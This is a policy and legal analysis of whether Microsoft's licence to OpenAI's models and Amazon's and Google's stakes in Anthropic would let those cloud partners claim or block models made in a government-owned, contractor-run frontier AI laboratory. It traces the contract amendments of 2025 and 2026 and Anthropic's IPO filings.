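# Cloud Partners' Rights to Frontier AI Models and Government-Run Laboratories

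## Government-owned laboratories and the two ways a private right can stand in the way

The United States pays private organisations to run nearly all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Several writers have proposed a public laboratory for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The companies with the skill to run one already have obligations to their cloud partners, which sell them computing capacity and also hold shares in them or rights to their models. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. If the government hired OpenAI to build models in a public laboratory, Microsoft might be able to claim what the laboratory made or keep the government from having it.

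The proposals differ in how much they would leave in private hands. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a contractor-run research centre under the Department of Commerce. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into government agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence under direct government control, and cites a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project.

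Private models have already entered the existing laboratories. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI committed to working with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from three weapons laboratories to share. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged tools and computing credits to a research consortium in October 2026. In both cases the developer supplies a tool but does not run the laboratory.

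### Who owns, who works, who pays

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a private organisation, called the operator, supplies the managers and staff. The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to operate what became Los Alamos. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the contract was meant to recruit first-rate scientific talent, and Congress carried the model over into the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Contractors operate 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, according to Higinbotham's *DOE Overview*. Most laboratories across the government, however, have federal staff.

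Los Alamos still works this way. Triad National Security operates the laboratory under a contract that dates from 2018 and runs to October 2028. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists Triad's members as the Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University. Triad employs the scientists, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, sets the mission and grades the results.

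The government covers Triad's allowable costs and pays it a fee. For fiscal 2024 the fee was $50.4 million out of a possible $52.9 million, according to *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024). About half of it was fixed, and the rest, an award fee, depended on a grade from the National Nuclear Security Administration. Under the agency's *Fiscal Year 2025 DOE/NNSA Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024), an agency official alone decides the amount of the award fee after scoring six goals, with the most money tied to nuclear weapons work. The agency's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gave Triad a "Very Good" for fiscal 2025, worth 89 percent of the award fee, but criticized cost and schedule overruns in construction.

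The government has a good deal of control over the laboratory's purpose and can impose financial penalties for poor work, but it has less control over how the work is done. Triad chooses its staff, proposes technical solutions and directs some discretionary research money. The system also leaves room for private interests, since contractor staff, as Higinbotham notes, can assert copyrights, consult for industry and join start-ups that grow out of laboratory technology.

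Honeywell, an industrial company, already runs Sandia National Laboratories through a subsidiary, so a commercial AI developer would not be out of place as an operator. Its other business would be unusual, however. OpenAI (2025) announced a commitment to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An annual fee on the Los Alamos scale is very small by comparison. Reimbursed costs could be far larger than the fee, since they might include computing, but a developer forced to choose between the laboratory and its cloud partner would be unlikely to base its decision on the fee.

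Many of these laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers, but the two labels mean different things. "Government-owned, contractor-operated" describes who owns the site and who staffs it. "Federally funded research and development center" is a status under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, which reserves it for long-term research needs that neither agencies nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Los Alamos is both. The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee has a similar management contract but not the research-center status. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 such centers as of February 2026, ten of which do studies and analysis and do not resemble weapons laboratories.

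The status lets a center see government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor could not, including other companies' proprietary information. In return, the center must act independently and in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. Contract terms run up to five years, and the agency can renew them. Gallo notes that one Department of Energy laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to employ AI researchers.

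The conflict-of-interest duty would be difficult for a frontier developer to meet. The developer would have an obvious conflict if it sold models to the agencies its laboratory advises, and a less familiar one if it owed a cloud partner copies of its models. The agency would probably want that second conflict dealt with before signing. The regulation's ban on competing with private firms for federal research contracts applies to the center but not to its parent company, so the developer could still carry on its ordinary business.

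### What there is to have a right in

A frontier model has several components, and a contract can treat each of them differently. The architecture is the network's design, including the number and kind of layers and how they connect. The weights are the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions or more. Inference code runs the trained model, and finetuning code adjusts the weights further for some purpose. Anyone who has the weights and inference code can run the model without help from its developers.

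Model rights are rights to use finished models and products. Research rights are rights to the methods used to develop the models, including how the developer chose and cleaned the data, the order in which it trained on that data, and the small experiments it used to predict whether a large run would work. A company with the weights can use the current model, but it needs the methods to build the next one. The terms OpenAI announced make the same distinction, with one expiry for Microsoft's rights to architecture, weights, inference code and finetuning code, and another for its rights to "confidential methods".

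In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, lists datasets, data pipelines, training routines and evaluation tools among the things a government could reallocate, but argues that much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, so a government cannot seize it. That seems right, and it applies equally to cloud partners, because even a partner with full research rights cannot license what a team knows only by working together.

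Developers protect most of this by secrecy and contract. A patent lets its holder stop everyone else from using an invention, generally for twenty years from filing, but the applicant has to publish a description good enough for a skilled person to repeat the work. Few developers would publish their training recipe on those terms, and patenting weights makes little sense when it takes years and the next model will supersede them within months. Federal trade secret law protects information that has value because competitors lack it, provided the holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The protection lasts only as long as the secret does, and the holder has no claim against a rival who works out the same method independently. Copyright covers the code that people write, but it is doubtful that it covers weights, since American copyright requires a human author and a training run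 produces the weights.

A patent binds everyone, including people who have never heard of it, whereas a contractual right to a secret binds mainly the company that made the promise. A cloud partner with a grievance about a government laboratory would therefore go first to the developer that promised it the model, and demand that the developer perform the contract or pay damages.

### Owner, exclusive licensee, non-exclusive licensee

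The owner of a model or a method may use it, let others use it, refuse to let them, or sell it. A licence is permission to use something that the owner still owns. If the licence is exclusive, the owner may not give anyone else the same permission within the licence's scope and, depending on the wording, may have to stop using the model or method too. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner can give the same permission to anyone.

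Whether a private right stands in the way depends largely on its scope. An exclusive licence to sell a model through one kind of online service does not cover a copy running on a government machine in New Mexico. Under copyright law, an exclusive licensee can sue infringers in its own name, while a non-exclusive licensee generally cannot.

Microsoft's position has moved from one category to the other. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, would become non-exclusive. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* explains that this lets OpenAI grant comparable rights to others without breaching its agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore grant such rights to the government.

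### Shutting the government out, or coming in with it

A private right can obstruct a public laboratory in two quite different ways, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

Suppose the operator trains a new model in the laboratory, and a cloud partner holds an exclusive licence broad enough to cover it. The developer has promised not to let anyone else, including the government, use the model. If the promise holds, the partner's right to exclude others prevents the government from using a model it has paid for.

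If the partner holds only a right to a copy, it has a right of access. The government can still run the model on its own machines, while the partner runs the same model in its own data centres and perhaps finetunes it or sells access to it. But if officials later decide that the model is too dangerous to run without some safeguard, or that it should not run at all, their decision controls only the government's copy.

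An exclusive licence can obstruct a government-owned laboratory in both ways, through the partner's right to exclude other users and through its own right of access, while a non-exclusive licence by itself can do so only through the right of access. To deal with a right to exclude, the government needs the partner's consent to one more user, and the partner loses some market advantage but keeps everything it uses. To deal with a right of access, the government needs the partner to give up its copy of the model or never receive one, and a partner that has built products on the developer's models will put a very different price on that.

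Shareholding alone belongs in neither group. It gives an investor a claim on profits and perhaps a vote, but no right to hold the weights or forbid their delivery to a customer.

The second kind of obstruction matters only to a government that wants exclusive public control, meaning that it alone decides who may hold, run or change a model. In a discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might gradually tighten its control over AI developers, a co-author remarked that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. A government could hold clean title to a set of weights and still share control with every licensee that had a copy.

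### The obstacle argument

People who doubt that a contractor-run AI laboratory could be truly public have an argument available in the partners' contracts. No author appears to have set it out in full, so the version here is a reconstruction. jhallard comes fairly close, with an account of how cloud companies' investments and computing contracts would entangle any government that took over a developer, but the entanglement there is financial and licences play no part in it. The argument needs five premises:

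1. A cloud partner holds a right in the developer's models or methods.
2. That right covers work done in the government laboratory.
3. No secrecy rule stops the developer from honouring it.
4. The government cannot remove the right at a cost it would accept.
5. What remains of the right defeats exclusive public control.

If all five hold, hiring that developer cannot give the government exclusive control of what the laboratory makes. If any one fails, the argument fails for that partner and that model, though it may still hold for another partner or model.

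The first premise can be checked by reading the contracts, and the answer differs from partner to partner. The second is harder to settle, because the operator would bring its existing weights, code and methods and then produce new things under the government contract (contract work). A licence could easily cover one and not the other. A new model may also start from existing weights, so the two will not always be easy to separate. Federal rules on who owns a contractor's output matter here as much as the partner's licence.

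Secrecy, the subject of the third premise, helps the government against a cloud partner's right of access but not against a right to exclude. If the law forbids the developer to give a classified model to people without clearance, a right of access to that model is worth little while the ban lasts. But classifying the model does not release the developer from a promise to deliver it to no one but the partner.

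The fourth premise depends mostly on what counts as "acceptable", since a government with enough money and legal power can remove almost any private right. jhallard argues that coercing a frontier developer would destroy what the government wanted, because key researchers would leave and investors would be scared off. Only part of this argument applies to ending a cloud partner's licence, which need not affect the researchers but could well alarm the investors and suppliers the developer depends on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours a public-private partnership, expects companies and investors to insist on clear terms of access and a share of the benefits before they take part.

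The fifth premise almost always holds for a right to exclude, because a government that may not use the model does not control it. For a right of access, it depends on what the partner can do with its copy and how strictly one reads "only the government decides". A partner plainly shares control if it may run the model on its own hardware and retrain it as it likes, but this is much less certain if the partner has never received a copy under its right.

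## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and methods

Outsiders know the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI mostly from press releases. The companies signed a contract in 2019, rewrote it several times, and summarised the latest versions in short joint announcements in October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. A court would enforce the contract, not the summaries. Where the summaries are vague, outsiders can only identify the plausible readings and judge which is most likely.

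### The 2019 agreement and its AGI clause

Microsoft (2019) announced the partnership that July, with a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and an exclusive arrangement to supply its computing through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI presented the licence as a way to pay for computing without becoming a product company. It would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The offer excluded anything OpenAI might build after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI).

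The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its original mission. Microsoft was a co-defendant. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short item in The Verge, reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces almost the same words to OpenAI's 2018 charter.

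The Verge's item does not include the contract's definition of the property that Microsoft licensed. For a government laboratory, that definition matters more than the definition of AGI because it might determine whether Microsoft's rights extend to a model that OpenAI trains for someone else. In a 2017 email that appears in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, sketched a path from non-profit to company to "government project", with question marks in place of the date. It is unclear whether the contract provides for such a project.

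An early example of the licence is GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI licensed exclusively to Microsoft. Musk complained on social media that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a text message that later became an exhibit, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". He added that OpenAI could still release its work by selling access through its API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. Microsoft therefore had the right to use the model and to exclude others from it, although other companies could still use it through OpenAI's API.

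Microsoft invested more in OpenAI in 2021 and 2023. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned summary of the court papers, links each investment to a new joint development agreement that gave Microsoft exclusive cloud and commercial rights. If that is right, the 2019 text is only a rough guide to the later agreements.

The definition of AGI changed. In December 2024 The Information reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so OpenAI would have had to meet both.

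According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI. If it did, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing everything developed afterward. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI. The Information likewise described Microsoft's access as lasting through 2030 unless the board cut it off.

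The Decoder, however, relays the account of a source who expected Microsoft to get any technology that OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it amounted to AGI. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies", or with the October 2025 announcement, in which the two companies presented rights to post-AGI models as new. The source may have had a later draft in mind, or may have been wrong.

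The AGI clause might have freed a government laboratory from the licence. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have lost its claim to later models, perhaps including the laboratory's, without any official having to negotiate for that. But the clause was never dependable, because the profit test depended on OpenAI's ability to earn an enormous sum, and a model that runs only inside a weapons laboratory would do little to demonstrate that ability.

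### The October 2025 terms

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and a definitive agreement the following month, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Microsoft then held roughly 27 percent of the corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have held 32.5 percent. Game Industry Library (2026) summarises Microsoft's quarterly filing for the end of 2025, which gives the same 27 percent and total funding commitments of $13 billion, of which Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion. The percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI announced another funding round in February 2026. In April the companies called Microsoft a "major shareholder" without giving a percentage.

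The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products by two years, through 2032, and included models that OpenAI makes after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Neither company has defined the guardrails or named anyone to judge whether they are appropriate. The phrase might oblige Microsoft to take precautions when it uses a post-AGI model, or it might allow OpenAI to withhold the model until the precautions exist. Only the second reading would much help a government that wanted to keep a dangerous model out of Microsoft's data centres. The companies left the phrase out when they restated the 2032 date in April 2026, so it is unclear whether the condition still applies.

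Research rights had a different end date, lasting until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but the panel would have to verify it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had named no panel members and published no criteria, and that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not share a definition of AGI. In practice, the research rights would run through 2030, with some unpredictable chance of ending earlier.

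The agreement also lifted the old ban and let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep its models under compute thresholds, which limited the size of the systems used to train them. OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft could therefore use OpenAI's methods to train its own frontier model.

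If OpenAI's staff developed a better training method at a public laboratory and Microsoft's research rights extended to it, the method could end up in a Microsoft model that contained none of the laboratory's weights. Officials guarding the weights would have no obvious way to notice.

Two of the October terms concern computing capacity. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had required OpenAI to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere. With that right, Microsoft might have argued that OpenAI could not train a model on a government supercomputer without first offering the work to Azure. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. This commitment gives Microsoft no claim to any model, but it could still influence OpenAI's choices. Work done on government machines would presumably not count towards the $250 billion, so if OpenAI moved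 much of its training to a public laboratory, it might end up paying for Azure capacity it did not need.

The remaining terms allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if the models met certain capability criteria. OpenAI could also develop "some products" jointly with third parties, but any of these that customers reached through an API had to run on Azure. Microsoft's rights did not cover consumer hardware. These terms suggest that Microsoft's exclusivity had been broader before, since OpenAI would hardly have needed to negotiate for freedoms it already had. A government that hires OpenAI to build a model is also a third party developing something with it, so under the October terms it would have had to ask whether its project was among the products Microsoft had agreed to allow.

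### API access for national security customers

One October term allowed OpenAI to provide API access to "US government national security customers" on any cloud. This permission is much narrower than an exemption from Microsoft's licence for national security work.

Azure had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's API, so an agency whose secure systems ran on another company's cloud could not get the API there. The October term lifted that restriction for such agencies. Microsoft's licence still covered the same models, including their weights and code, whichever cloud the agency used. The agency could send requests and receive answers but did not acquire any weights, while OpenAI and the cloud provider kept the model.

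A laboratory would need permission to do much more than that, including to train new models, store their weights on its own machines and alter them. The wording might also exclude some laboratories. The weapons laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration are plainly national security customers, but the research centre that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed under the Department of Commerce might not be.

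OpenAI's project at Los Alamos, which predates the October agreement, is a better guide to how the exclusive licence affected the use of models on government hardware. Microsoft took part even though the government owned the machine. Microsoft may have been involved mainly for its engineering, but its involvement is also consistent with a licence that made it difficult for OpenAI to give weights to a laboratory without Microsoft.

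### From exclusive to non-exclusive

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement saying that the October terms still stood (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which store nothing between requests, and this included stateless requests that came out of the Amazon partnership. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it did not change.

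This lasted two months. Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI became free to serve all its products on any cloud. That made the national security term largely redundant. Microsoft remained the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products would still ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Taken literally, this means Microsoft would keep its priority even if it could support a product but chose not to. In *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, Malik (2026) reads the "and" as "or", which is probably what the companies meant.

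Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't include the percentage or the cap. In February the companies had said that the revenue share always included income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so it seems to cover a broad range of income. If it also covers what the government pays OpenAI to run a laboratory, Microsoft would receive part of that public money. This would not restrict what the laboratory could do, but the agency would want to know about it before agreeing on a fee.

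Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and quotes The Verge saying the same. That is clearly right for the payments. It is very probably right for model rights too, since the licence now has a fixed end date and the companies attached no AGI condition to it. The phrase is weaker evidence about research rights, because it describes only the payments.

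OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's model licence early by declaring AGI. This change was good for Microsoft but removed an option that a government might have liked. The licence runs to the end of 2032 unless the companies renegotiate, so a laboratory that OpenAI began to operate in 2027 could spend its entire first five-year term under it. The companies have renegotiated often enough to suggest that these rights are open to bargaining.

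No later change to the licence is apparent. Malik's July 2026 article describes the partnership as "revised again", but the terms it gives all match those of April, so it looks like a late account of the same amendment. At the end of October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), which covers the $10 billion that Microsoft had just earned from OpenAI in a single quarter, still described the $250 billion Azure purchase as planned.

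### What happened to the research rights

The companies did not mention research rights in April. Three outcomes are possible, and they have quite different consequences for a laboratory.

Microsoft's research rights may continue on the October terms, until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030. The companies called the April agreement an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change. Alternatively, the companies may have abolished the panel along with the rest of the AGI clause, which would leave 2030 as the only end date. Or Microsoft may have given up its research rights altogether. The evidence for this is that the April announcement mentions only a licence to intellectual property "for models and products".

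That last outcome seems the least likely. In October the companies used nearly the same phrase for the model rights alone and dealt with research rights separately, so its reuse in April is weak evidence about research rights. It would also be strange for Microsoft to give up more than four years of access to OpenAI's methods without either company mentioning it in an announcement that covered custom chips and cybersecurity. There is little evidence for choosing between the other two outcomes.

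It is just as unclear whether the research rights are still exclusive. The October announcement referred to Microsoft's "exclusive IP rights" in general, and the April change applied to the licence for models and products. If the research rights survive and remain exclusive, OpenAI could presumably still use its own methods inside a government laboratory, since exclusivity has never stopped it from doing its own research. But it might not be free to license those methods to the government or to whichever organisation replaced it as operator. The government has changed the operator of Los Alamos before, and a successor to OpenAI would need the methods to carry on the work.

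An agency considering OpenAI as an operator should ask to read the contract. The request would be ordinary given the disclosure duties of a federally funded research center, although OpenAI might need Microsoft's consent to comply. The public may eventually see more of the contract too. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. American securities rules generally require a company that goes public to file its most important contracts, though it can redact sensitive passages.

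### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Suppose OpenAI's staff train a model in a government laboratory, for the government's own research, and the model never runs anywhere else. If the model counts as OpenAI's intellectual property, would Microsoft's claim to it be a research right or a model right?

The October wording is unclear about whether models kept for internal use count as research IP. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. The next sentence begins "Beyond that" and says that research IP excludes architecture, weights, inference code and finetuning code, among other things, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to these. But a model consists of very little besides its architecture and weights, so it is hard to see how it can be research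 IP if its weights are not.

"Beyond that" could mean "apart from those models". Research rights would then cover the whole of a model for internal use, including its weights, and the exclusions would apply only to other models. The main argument for this reading is that courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every phrase in a contract some effect, and the example would have little effect if it covered an internal model without its architecture, weights and code. The reading would also make commercial sense, because developers build many models that they never sell, to test an idea or to help train other models, and it is natural to think of these as part of the research. Under this reading, Microsoft's right to the laboratory's model would end when its research rights end, no later than 2030.

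"Beyond that" could also mean "furthermore", in which case the exclusions apply to every model, internal or not. Research IP would then cover what OpenAI knows about its internal models, such as how it trained them and what it learned from them, while the weights would fall under model rights. The definition supports this reading, since weights are not a method and the exclusions make no exception for internal models. Microsoft's right to the laboratory's weights would then last through 2032.

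The copy of OpenAI's announcement on Microsoft's website lacks the comma after "Beyond that", which makes the sentence harder to read but doesn't favour either meaning. Some of the press coverage gave a third interpretation. According to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, Microsoft's rights to weights and code would end in all cases with the panel's verdict or in 2030. That conflicts with the 2032 date for models and is probably a mistake, though an understandable one.

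The interpretation that research rights cover the whole internal model seems somewhat better, because otherwise the example would refer to almost nothing. Planning a laboratory around that interpretation would still be unwise. The end date also depends on how the April amendment affected research rights, as the table shows.

| Effect of the April 2026 amendment on research rights | End of Microsoft's right if the whole internal model falls under research rights | End of Microsoft's right if the weights and code fall under model rights |
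|---|---|---|
| No change | When the panel verifies AGI, or the end of 2030 at the latest | End of 2032 |
| The AGI condition is gone, the rights remain | End of 2030 | End of 2032 |
| The rights are gone | Already over | End of 2032 |

Only one of the six combinations clearly leaves Microsoft without a right to the model in 2027, and it depends on the least likely account of what happened in April. Keeping a model internal would therefore not, by itself, deny Microsoft rights to it. More probably, those rights would end two years earlier.

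Even those two years are doubtful, because a laboratory's model may not count as "internal". The companies most likely had in mind models that stay inside OpenAI. If government scientists from several weapons laboratories use a model every day, OpenAI has in effect supplied it to a customer, even if OpenAI's own employees run the machines. Microsoft could then argue that model rights apply on either interpretation. A model that OpenAI's staff train purely for experiments fits "research only" better.

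The word "intended" is also ambiguous. An agency might commission a model as an experiment, find that it works well, and put it into regular use a year later. The announcements do not make clear whether the original intention would still count.

### What Microsoft can still block and what it can still use

Before the April amendment, Microsoft could have objected to OpenAI giving the government a set of weights, because its exclusive licence was broad and none of the few specific exceptions covered a public laboratory that trained and kept its own models. The amendment removed that objection. Microsoft's priority on Azure is a much weaker restriction. It concerns the order in which OpenAI's products reach customers, and a model that OpenAI builds to run on isolated government machines is probably not a product that "ships". If OpenAI later sold a version commercially, that version would go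 to Azure first. Any exclusivity that survives in the research rights would be more serious, for the reason given above about replacing the operator.

The amendment, by contrast, barely changed Microsoft's access. Microsoft's licence still covers everything it needs to run OpenAI's models and train them further. The amendment therefore doesn't help a government that wants exclusive public control, because OpenAI's new freedom to license others does not reduce its obligations to Microsoft.

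How much OpenAI must deliver to Microsoft depends on when it has to hand a model over, which the companies have not disclosed. OpenAI has delivered weights at least once, when it gave Microsoft a copy of GPT-3. The contract might require it to deliver every model as soon as training ends, only the models it releases, or only those Microsoft requests. If the duty begins with a commercial release, Microsoft might never receive a model that stays in the laboratory, even though the licence covers it.

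## Amazon's and Google's agreements with Anthropic

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and offer its Claude models to their own cloud customers. Anthropic appears to have disclosed no licence like the one Microsoft holds from OpenAI, and without such a licence the first premise of the obstacle argument is false for Amazon and Google. Their shares, loans and very large computing contracts would not entitle them to a laboratory's model, but could affect whether Anthropic could afford to run the laboratory.

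Outsiders can see more of these agreements than of OpenAI's because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and American law required it to file a registration statement first. It filed the statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Google, the chip company Broadcom and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

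Rijo's list includes office leases and a chip lease, but no contract for cloud hosting or for the resale of Claude. American rules let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends heavily on them, and Anthropic presumably left out its cloud contracts on that basis. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including prices, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the capacity units behind Amazon's. As a result, the public knows rather little about what the partners may do with Claude, though it knows a good deal about what they own and what Anthropic owes them.

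### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these have the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except on voting and conversion, and their holders can vote only where the law requires it. Delaware company law, which governs Anthropic, generally requires a separate vote when a change to the company's charter would harm one class of shares in particular, but a contract to run a laboratory does not change the charter. Class N shares usually become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a buyer of Amazon's shares could cast votes that Amazon could not.

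Even with votes, neither partner would have much power. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. Court filings from 2025, reported by Data Center Dynamics, show that Google had no board seat and no right to send an observer.

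According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap. Because the investors can waive them, the caps probably exist for the investors' benefit, perhaps to keep regulators or accountants from treating either company as a controlling owner. A government that wanted to limit the partners' ownership could not rely on these caps.

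*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Google held 13.4 percent of the outstanding shares after the offering and Amazon held 14.6 percent. Amazon's figure is above 12 percent even though Amazon chose not to waive its 12 percent cap. The most likely explanation is that the cap uses a larger share count. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12 percent of about 16.1 billion, which is between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion that would exist if Anthropic issued every share its plans and notes allow.

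Amazon also has the remainder of $6.2 billion in interest-free convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Notes for 293 million shares converted at the offering. Notes for another 1.55 billion shares did not fit under the cap and will convert at the end of each quarter if there is room. Anthropic must repay any note that matures unconverted, and Amazon can choose to take the repayment by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

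Amazon has little reason to let that happen. At the offering price of $83, the shares it would get by converting the remaining notes were worth about $128 billion, while the loan is about $5.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats the notes as already converted for practical purposes. A set-off would in any case move money only between Amazon and Anthropic. It would not extend to the money the government paid for a laboratory, let alone to what the laboratory made.

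### Money still to come

Both partners have promised further financing. According to Zinner's account of the October filing, Amazon would provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reached computing capacity milestones. Google would provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request through December 2030 if it met revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing agreements with other companies.

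In April, the two companies had announced larger investments. Amazon announced an initial $5 billion and up to $20 billion more. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google offered $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, and Fortune (2026) repeated those figures in June. Rijo, writing about the exhibits, also reports that $30 billion of Google's funding is tied to revenue targets.

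The summaries of the agreement are hard to reconcile, and the signed text would override any of them. Rijo's $30 billion would match Zinner's numbers if it included the $10 billion of preferred shares that Google had already bought, but money already paid can hardly depend on future revenue. Zinner's $20 billion seems the safer figure for what remained in October. It fits the final prospectus, since Google bought $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, and Zinner reports that this purchase cut the remaining financing from $20 billion to $10 billion.

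| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic after the offering | 14.6 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Ownership cap, which the investor can waive | 12 percent | 14.99 percent |
| General voting rights | None | None |
| Unconverted notes | About $5.2 billion | None |
| Further financing after the offering | Up to $15 billion | Up to $10 billion |

The conditions on this money could give a partner some leverage. If Anthropic moved training to government machines and took up AWS capacity more slowly, it might reach Amazon's milestones late, which would delay the $15 billion. If it assigned its best researchers to the laboratory and its products suffered, it might miss Google's revenue targets, and Google could defer payment.

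Anthropic could withstand either outcome. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The $25 billion that the two partners could still withhold is about a tenth of those two sums combined, though the same threat would have been far more serious in 2024.

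### Rights that a laboratory contract might trigger

Investors without voting rights often have other protections, such as the right to approve certain transactions, receive information, or demand repayment if the company changes hands. In Anthropic's case, these would most likely be in the investors' rights agreement and the financing agreements. Press coverage of the exhibits has focused on the money and does not appear to have identified any right that a laboratory contract would trigger. This is weak evidence that no such right exists, given how much Anthropic redacted, though the redactions Rijo describes are mostly numbers.

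Change-of-control clauses typically apply when someone acquires most of a company's votes or assets, which is some guide to what might cause trouble. Running a laboratory for the government involves neither, but Schneier's proposal to turn the developers into government agencies would clearly involve both.

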